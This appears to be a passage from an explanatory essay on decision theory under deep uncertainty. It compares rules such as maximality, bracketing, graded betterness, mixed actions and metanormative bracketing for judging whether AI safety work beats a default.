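|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, the better option for person 2 depends on the state, so only person 1 counts, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C is better than A for person 2 in both states, and person 2 gains more than person 1 loses, so C beats A. The ranking is circular because person 2 is set aside in the first two comparisons but counted in the third.

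Some philosophers hold that, by definition, "better than" can't go in a circle. Kollin and colleagues answer that the ranking can be about which option to choose instead of which is better. A more practical worry is that when all three options are available, each is beaten by another. Kollin and colleagues suggest ruling out an option only if another option beats it and everything it beats. All three options in the circle are then permissible, but a slightly worse copy of A is not.

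A circle might also let a trader exploit someone. Suppose a person who holds A can swap it for a slightly worse version, A−. If they refuse, they can swap A for B, and if they refuse that, for C. Looking ahead, they see that they would take C at the last step, so they would take B at the step before. The first choice is therefore between A− and B. Bracketing favours A−, so they end up with a worse version of what they already had.

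Kollin and colleagues avoid this by giving total value priority. Before bracketing, the person discards any plan they should abandon based on a comparison of totals. This rules out keeping A or ending with A−, because C has a higher total than either and is still available. The remaining plans end in B or C, and person 1's welfare favours B. The person never accepts A−, but they have to choose B over A− even though bracketing alone would rank A− above B.

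This answers the charge of exploitation, but Kollin and colleagues aren't confident that it is the best rule for a series of decisions. The rule may not recommend gathering information that would change whom the person should set aside. That is a serious gap for AI safety, where a study might show whether a project helps or harms people whose prospects are currently indeterminate.

### People, moments or regions

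The verdict can also depend on what counts as a beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues consider whole persons, short episodes within a person's life, and regions of space and time.

**Whole persons.** People are the most natural choice morally, but an act can change who is born, since even a small change in the timing of conception produces a different child. Clifton, one of the competition's judges, raised this problem in a comment on Impartial Partially's essay. Suppose Alice will exist and have a happy life only if we choose A. If nonexistence counts as zero welfare, A is better for her, so bottom-up bracketing has to include her and everyone else in her position, perhaps the whole population of a utopia. The total is then likely to be indeterminate again.

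Suppose act A would save Mel from malaria and also create a new person, Alice. Impartial Partially doubts that people who never exist have any level of welfare, which would allow us to set Alice aside if her life would be happy. But the paper does count a terrible life as a reason against creating her. If nobody knows how likely or how bad Alice's suffering would be, it is permissible either to do A or not to. If her life might be good or bad, she provides no reason either way, so the choice depends on Mel's welfare.

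Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested treating different possible people as counterparts if their minds would have common causes, such as shared ancestry. Bracketing could then set aside many more future people, because a happy person in one outcome would correspond to someone similar in the other. *Impartial Partially* rejects invented counterparts because they conflict with the idea that individuals matter.

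An act may affect the same person in both clear and unclear ways. One commenter described an act that gives you a snack now but leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a century. The act also slightly changes the chance of a long dictatorship, in a direction nobody can judge. If the person who would step on the glass might also live under the dictatorship, bottom-up bracketing sets that person aside and judges the act by the snack alone. Treating moments of life, rather than whole lives, as beneficiaries would keep the injury in the comparison.

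AI safety work could face the same problem. If superintelligence might let people now alive live for 1,400 years, as Bostrom supposes, their lives would extend into the part of the future that nobody can judge. Even in case 1, the programme might then be incomparable with the default over each person's whole life. Bracketing could still favour the programme if it counted episodes instead of whole lives, because it would keep the next few decades and set aside the later centuries.

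Clifton thinks bracketing is more likely to guide action if we apply it to regions of space and time. A region of Earth in the distant future might contain one happy person if we choose A and a different one if we choose B. Since nobody knows which is more likely, the options are incomparable for that region, and we can set it aside without deciding how to compare the two people. The region containing Earth in the next few decades would remain, and in case 1 it would favour the programme. But Clifton concedes that regions don't seem morally relevant in themselves. *Impartial Partially* argues that a theory based on moral reasons should therefore use people instead, even if doing so gives fewer answers.

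The judges liked the essay's case for bottom-up bracketing but doubted that it would guide many decisions. One was pessimistic even about bed nets, because a donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no clear way to weigh these effects against each other. The difficulty is at least as great for AI safety work, which could determine whether the far future contains human descendants or digital minds created by an AI system. If all those possible individuals count, bottom-up bracketing may not favour the programme in case 1, even though the programme would certainly lower the risk to everyone now alive.

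## Do other decision rules give AI safety work a clear verdict?

Bracketing gives a verdict by leaving out some effects, while other proposals count every effect but replace maximality with another decision rule. Some of these rules can favour AI safety work, but each requires an assumption that maximality does not.

### How one function can block a verdict

Suppose a safety programme is worth between −0.01 and 1,000, and the default is worth 0. Under maximality, the two are incomparable, and would be even if the upper figure were a million. But a little evidence that raised the lower figure to 0.01 would make the programme robustly positive.

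Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, gives a starker case. A group of beings faces a lifetime of torture, and someone can do nothing or take an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Maximality permits doing nothing. Lewis, in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, calls rules of this kind "radically anti-majoritarian", because a single credence function in the set can block a comparison that all the others support.

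Lewis accepts the veto for someone who has no idea which functions are more plausible, but thinks people nearly always have some idea. A person who says the chance of rain could be 0.05 or 0.7 usually finds one figure more reasonable. One commenter on Vinding's essay replied that if a function is less plausible than another, the person should already have dropped it, so the functions left in the representor are the ones they can't rank. Vinding finds it odd that people could sort functions into plausible and implausible but make no finer distinctions.

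More evidence doesn't always remove the veto. Suppose a coin of unknown bias lands heads 90 times in 100 tosses. If the starting opinion counts for as much as two earlier tosses, one heads and one tails, the probability of heads is about 0.89. If it counts for as much as 1,001 earlier tosses, all but one of them tails, the probability is still only about 0.08. A representor that includes starting opinions of every weight therefore stays as wide as it was before the first toss, a problem known as belief inertia. Limiting every starting opinion to the weight of ten tosses narrows the range to between 0.82 and 0.91, but someone would have to justify choosing ten. The problem is worse for AI safety because nobody has evidence comparable to 100 tosses on whether safety research speeds up AI.

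The torture case is a convincing objection to maximality, but it depends on the possible harm being tiny. Many of the harms that critics attribute to AI safety work are larger. In DiGiovanni's model of AI control, the worst of the six cases was a loss about twice as large as the biggest gain. A rule that ignored only trivial objections would still count that loss.

### Acting on a best guess

Someone with precise credences can always compare AI safety work with the default. Lewis defends this approach but thinks it leaves open why people would feel clueless about the far future even if they were sure that their credences should be precise. Building on ideas from Amanda Askell and Philip Trammell, Lewis suggests that the feeling comes from fragile credences, meaning ones that more thought could easily change.

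Suppose two people both value a safety project at +2. The first has a resilient estimate that no amount of thought would change. The second expects a month of study to move the estimate to either +12 or −8, with equal probability. If they have to decide today, both should go ahead. But if the second person can wait, studying first and going ahead only in the good case has an expected value of +6. On this view, it is fine to name a number, but a mistake to name it after a few minutes and then spend months on easier questions that matter less. A funder of AI safety should perhaps spend less time estimating how many papers a grant will produce, and more time estimating whether the research will speed up AI.

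Lewis's evidence that rough numbers are useful comes from forecasting. In December 2017, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, after looking into the politics of almost none of the 27 countries. No country did, and the forecast earned a Brier score of 0.02, on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. Across many questions, Lewis averaged about 0.23, and the median forecaster averaged about 0.32 on the same questions. Someone whose representor included a function that made a referendum more likely than not would have had no view on whether to take an even bet against it, and so might have turned down a bet they would have won.

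DiGiovanni objects that it is circular to defend precise probabilities by saying they lead to better decisions, because the standard for "better" already assumes precise probabilities. This seems too quick as a reply to Lewis, since a bet on a referendum pays the same whatever anyone thinks about probability. The weaker point in Lewis's argument is still the inference from referendums to the far future.

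DiGiovanni also objects that any exact number would be arbitrary. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, answers that this confuses the question of how to find the right credence with the question of which credence the evidence best supports. The second question may have a precise answer even if nobody has a reliable method for finding it. A commenter then imagined an "Anti-Richard", who has the same evidence as Chappell but whose best guess is that starting a nuclear war would be good for the world, and asked why we should trust one over the other. Chappell replied that no neutral procedure can settle this, just as none can prove to a determined sceptic that the past is a guide to the future, so people have to look at the claims and judge.

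The comparison with scepticism works well for nuclear war but less well for AI safety. Hardly anyone sincerely believes that a nuclear war would be good, whereas well-informed people disagree about whether founding a safety-minded AI company, or campaigning for a pause, makes a catastrophe less likely. Each of these people can get a clear verdict from their own best guess, but their verdicts will differ. Even DiGiovanni's model gave opposite signs under two ways of averaging.

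Another argument for best guesses is practical. If people really are clueless, nothing they choose is a mistake, so they may as well act as if they aren't. As *A case for ignoring unawareness* notes, DiGiovanni convincingly answers that if they are clueless, their other moral reasons should decide. Assuming that impartial reasons give guidance could lead someone away from what they ought to do.

### Degrees of betterness

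Vinding keeps imprecise credences but drops the idea that one option must be either better than another or incomparable with it. He accepts that being better on every probability function may be enough for a full preference, but he thinks a person without a full preference can still have a reason to lean one way.

His illustrative measure uses the range of each option's expected values. Let M be the midpoint of the range and h its half-width, which is half the distance from one end to the other. If neither option is better on every function, the degree to which A is favoured over B is

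(M(A) − M(B)) / (h(A) + h(B))

The score runs from −1 to 1, and A scores 1 if it is better on every function. The table compares three possible ranges of value for AI safety work with a default worth exactly 0.

| Value of the work | Midpoint | Half-width | Graded score | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | Incomparable |
| −9 to 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0.05 | Incomparable |
| −20 to 10 | −5 | 15 | −0.33 | Incomparable |

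The measure separates cases that maximality treats alike, giving strong support to the first kind of work and almost none to the second. Near-term benefits affect the score but don't determine it alone. Bracketing favoured the programme in the last section's case 1 outright, but here it would score only about 0.00001, because its possible far-future effects are so much larger than the number of present lives it saves.

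Outliers are still a problem, because the score depends only on the two ends of the range. The third row could differ from the first by one very pessimistic function (and its mixtures with the others), yet the verdict changes from fairly strong support to moderate opposition. Under maximality, adding that function would not have changed the verdict. Vinding points out that a small shift in an endpoint moves the score only slightly, but people who disagree about AI often differ widely on the worst case. A measure that gave implausible functions less weight would be less sensitive to outliers. But a weighted average of probability functions is itself a single probability function, so using one would mean returning to a precise best guess.

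Vinding doesn't insist on this formula. He defends the midpoint as the least biased choice, since any other point would lean towards optimism or pessimism. Γ-maximin, an older rule, leans as far as possible towards pessimism by choosing the option with the best worst case. It clearly recommends the default over AI safety work in all three rows, and it would also recommend doing nothing in the torture case.

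The competition's judges raised several objections. One, from Clifton, is that adding the same background to both options can change the score's sign. Vinding's own illustration of this uses four functions, under which the background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1.

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 to 0 |
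| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 to 1 |

Adding the background changes the verdict from favouring A by 0.5 to favouring B by 0.5, even though the background could be the welfare of a distant civilisation that neither choice affects. Vinding replies that a comparison of total outcomes may reasonably depend on what else the totals include, and that maximality gives no ranking here in any case. But AI safety work and its default share everything in the universe that the work doesn't affect as background, and it would be strange if a funder had to estimate all of it before approving a grant. Clifton prefers to take the midpoint of the differences between the options, which the background can't change. This rule can rank options in a circle, though Clifton isn't sure that this rules it out.

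DiGiovanni worries that the endpoints are too vague for the score to have a definite sign. Whether this matters depends on how lopsided the range is. Suppose each endpoint could reasonably be 2 higher or lower. For work worth −2 to 10, the score then lies between 0.33 and 1, so the work is still favoured. For work worth −9 to 10, the score lies between about −0.16 and 0.26, so it could be positive or negative. After accounting for unawareness, DiGiovanni sees no reason to think that any strategy's best case is larger than its worst case. If he is right, most AI safety work resembles the second example. Vinding thinks the arguments for the best strategies are stronger than the arguments against them, and that comparing the most promising strategy with the least promising would widen the gap.

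Another judge wasn't sure what a degree of betterness would be, since preferring one option to another seems to be a yes-or-no matter. Vinding answers that people can place larger or smaller bets according to the score. His first choices are researching how to compare strategies and building up money and capable people. He suggests efforts to make future AI systems cooperative as one of the more tentative candidates for later.

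### Flipping a coin

Vinding shared second place in the competition with Impartial Partially. The judges withheld a separate prize of up to $50,000 for an entry that changed their minds. First place went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which appears in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Thornley accepts maximality for the sake of argument and tries to show that it rules out more than people think.

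Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true, so that your probability for it could be below 0.01 or above 0.99. You can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if the claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain life on every probability function. But if you toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles, you save 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of the claim. This beats the certain life on every function, so choosing the certain life is impermissible.

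The same thing can happen in AI safety. In this example, the representor contains two functions and their mixtures.

| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause advocacy | 10 | −10 |
| Work inside a laboratory | −10 | 10 |
| Half-hearted compromise | −1 | −1 |
| Coin flip between the first two | 0 | 0 |

The compromise might be a vague statement of concern that annoys the laboratories without slowing them. It is incomparable with pause advocacy and with laboratory work, but the coin flip between them beats it on both functions. Under standard assumptions, any option that isn't best on at least one function loses in this way to some mixture of the others. If coin flips are allowed, maximality therefore permits only options that are best on some function. This is the rule MacAskill applied to Jane.

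None of this shows that AI safety work beats the default. If the default is worth 0 on both functions, the coin flip only equals it, and the default, like the coin flip, beats the compromise. Pause advocacy, laboratory work and the default are then all permissible.

If each kind of work instead gained 12 when it went well and still lost 10 when it went badly, the coin flip would be worth 1 on both functions, so it would be robustly positive even though neither kind of work is by itself. A foundation could get the same protection by splitting its money, as long as half a grant does half as much good or harm and the two projects don't undermine each other. More generally, some mixture of safety projects beats the default if, on every function, at least one of the projects does. This condition is much easier to meet than finding a single project that beats the default on every function.

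Mixing projects helps only when each does well on the functions where the other does badly. It can hedge against uncertainty about whether outside pressure or inside influence makes a catastrophe less likely, which is a question of implementation robustness. But if all the projects aim to preserve human control, no mixture of them can remove a doubt about outcome robustness. Suppose that on a third function, human control leads to a worse future than AI control, so both kinds of work are worth −5. The coin flip is then also worth −5.

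Thornley advises avoiding options that aren't best on any function and choosing one that is uniquely best on some function. Comparing an option with its close neighbours helps identify the first kind. Thornley doubts that any amount of reflection could show that giving exactly $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than giving $4.99 and better than giving $5.01. One commenter pointed out that this doesn't rule out $5, because it might tie with its neighbours instead of losing to them. Another asked whether the test would rule out every donation to anyone. Thornley replied that extreme options, such as giving everything, could pass, but conceded that even these might fail if people distinguished between giving now and giving a millisecond later.

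Thornley suggests finding an option that is uniquely best on some function by using the probabilities you would state if forced to give numbers. This is close to ordinary expected value reasoning, but with a weaker justification. A precise Bayesian who campaigns for a pause thinks campaigning is the best option, whereas someone following Thornley's rule thinks only that it isn't ruled out, and could use a different function for the next decision.

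Clifton thinks that being best on one function is weak support for an option, because the same option may be terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be uniquely best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another. He wouldn't let such support override other moral considerations. He also doubts that people can tell which options are best on some function when they have so many to choose from.

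The third reservation is that you prefer the coin flip to the compromise only until the coin lands. If it lands heads, you are left with pause advocacy, which is incomparable with the compromise, so you no longer have any reason to go through with the plan. Clifton thinks that if you prefer neither of two options to a third, you shouldn't have to prefer a gamble between them to the third. Thornley answers that the rule never requires anyone to flip a coin, since a mixture can't be uniquely best on any function. The rule uses mixtures only to show what is wrong with options like the compromise.

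### Can a small credence settle the matter?

A wager is an argument about what to do given that people might not be clueless, without settling whether they are. Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, unless some other possibility cancels it out. He adds that a view on which people are clueless doesn't affect a decision, so any credible view that does give guidance can settle the decision.

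Suppose someone is 99% confident that they can't judge the long-run effects of AI safety work, and gives the other 1% to a model on which the work is worth 1,000. If the first view contributes nothing to the calculation, the expected value is +10.

DiGiovanni replies that being unable to judge an effect is different from judging it to be zero. If the first view puts the value of the work anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, weighting that view by 99% and adding the 10 from the 1% chance gives a total between −980 and 1,000. The 10 is a mild sweetener, too small to settle the choice when the range is almost 2,000 wide. The wager would succeed only if the worst loss on the first view, weighted by 99%, were less than 10.

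Chappell's argument works much better against people who think that the effects of present acts fade away. On that view, the long-run value of the work is close to zero, so a small credence in a model with lasting effects can dominate the calculation. DiGiovanni accepts that the argument might succeed against them. But the main doubt about AI safety work is that lasting effects could be bad, and adding a model in which they are good doesn't remove that doubt.

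Vinding thinks DiGiovanni's reply depends on maximality. On the graded measure, a range of −980 to 1,000 scores about 0.01, so the wager shifts the balance, though only slightly. DiGiovanni answers that if the degrees are vague, such a small shift may still leave the sign undetermined. Vinding also proposes a wager between decision rules. Someone unsure whether to accept maximality or a graded rule could follow the graded one, because it at least gives guidance and maximality permits following it. That is a fair reason to try the graded rule, but it doesn't make a score of 0.01 more reliable.

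In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell uses the philosopher Caspar Hare's work on incomparable goods to offer another way to reach a verdict. Suppose an Alpine holiday and a beach holiday are incomparable for you, even if one comes with an extra $20. Someone puts the two tickets in separate bags, without telling you which is where, and adds $20 to one bag. Hare argues that you should take the bag with the money, even though you know you would find the two bags incomparable once you saw the tickets. Your choice can be rational even if a better-informed version of you wouldn't agree with it. Chappell concludes that if nobody knows anything about the long-run effects of an act, its known benefits can settle whether to do it.

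But AI safety work and its default aren't symmetric like the bags, either of which could hold either ticket. People have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects from the work. Chappell accepts that people have to make a judgement call when they can see considerations on both sides. He suggests that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects too. This is plausible for saving a life or avoiding a nuclear war, though one commenter noted that human activity also causes enormous suffering on farms. His suggestion is a better defence of AI safety projects with a clear near-term benefit than of those whose near-term effects are disputed.

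### Setting aside views that give no verdict

Most people are unsure about ethics as well as the future. DiGiovanni uses this moral uncertainty to avoid an awkward result of his own argument, that impartial altruists can't even say that kicking a puppy has worse total consequences than leaving it alone. His proposal, metanormative bracketing, applies bracketing to whole views about how to choose, each of which combines a moral theory, standards for forming beliefs, and a rule for making decisions.

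Suppose you are deciding whether to kick a puppy, and you give 90% of your weight to impartial consequentialism with imprecise credences and maximality, 5% to a view that brackets out beneficiaries whose prospects are unclear, and 5% to following your conscience. The usual way to combine such views is to average how strongly each supports an option. But under the first view, kicking the puppy could be enormously better or enormously worse, so the average could be too, and the three views together give no verdict. DiGiovanni instead looks for the largest groups of views that together give a verdict. Here, that group consists of the other two views, and under both, you shouldn't kick the puppy.

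With more than two options, the comparisons can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. DiGiovanni's rule first removes any option if a single other option beats both it and everything it beats. If the views' verdicts are on a common scale, the rule then ranks the remaining options by how much they win or lose by.

The verdict on AI safety work then depends on which views remain. If bracketing over beneficiaries is among them, a programme gains support if it clearly lowers the risk to everyone alive, but not if it might raise that risk. DiGiovanni thinks the rule probably favours helping people and animals in the near term.

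A defender of AI safety might object that the stakes are much higher on some of the remaining views. Suppose you give 8% credence to a view on which bed nets are better than safety work by 1 unit, and 2% to a longtermist view with precise credences on which safety work is better by a million. A simple weighted sum favours safety work by almost 20,000. DiGiovanni answers that the two figures aren't on the same scale, because he finds the reasons for precise beliefs about the far future very weak. He admits that it isn't obviously unreasonable to favour longtermism here. Anyone who accepts the weighted sum is again relying on best guesses about the far future, and letting high stakes make up for low confidence in those guesses.

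The verdict may also depend on the decision, so a person could have good reason to help with AI safety occasionally without having reason to devote their life to it. DiGiovanni thinks that someone choosing a career may pick near-term work, since a career in AI safety would mean giving up a lot of good they could do now. But if a friend on an AI lab's safety team urgently needs strategic advice, giving it would sacrifice little near-term good. DiGiovanni thinks you should then follow whatever longtermist views you give some weight to.

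Metanormative bracketing also depends on how people divide up their views. DiGiovanni describes an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can leak it to the press or report it internally. If she counts her beliefs as one consequentialist view and one form of virtue ethics, both choices are permissible. If she splits each into two narrower views without changing the overall balance of reasons, every largest group of views that gives a verdict favours the leak. DiGiovanni leaves open how serious this problem is. It wouldn't make kicking puppies permissible, because almost every view condemns that, but AI safety work has no such consensus in its favour.

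### What each rule costs

Mogensen concluded in 2019 that no compelling decision theory gives serious weight to the long-term future, reflects how uncertain that future is, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists. The newer proposals haven't clearly overturned that conclusion. The table applies each rule to a choice between a safety programme worth anywhere from −9 to 10 and a default worth 0.

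| Rule | Verdict on the programme | Price of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Incomparable with the default | One function can block a comparison |
| Precise best guess | Better if the guess is above 0 | An arbitrary number may decide the sign |
| Γ-maximin | Worse than the default | Any risk of net harm counts decisively |
| Graded comparison | Better to degree 0.05 | The score depends on two vague endpoints |
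| Maximality with mixed actions | Permissible if best on some function | People can rarely tell which options qualify |
| Metanormative bracketing | Depends on the person's other views | People must decide how to divide and compare views |

The precise best guess gives AI safety work the clearest support, provided the guess is positive, but someone who finds imprecise credences convincing can't adopt it just to get an answer. They would give up less by using the graded rule, which is most useful for work whose possible harms are much smaller than its possible benefits. If evidence raised the lower end of the range from −9 to −1, the graded score would rise from 0.05 to 0.82, but the programme would still be incomparable with the default under maximality. If evidence raised the lower end above 0, the programme would rank above the default under every rule in the table that compares total effects.
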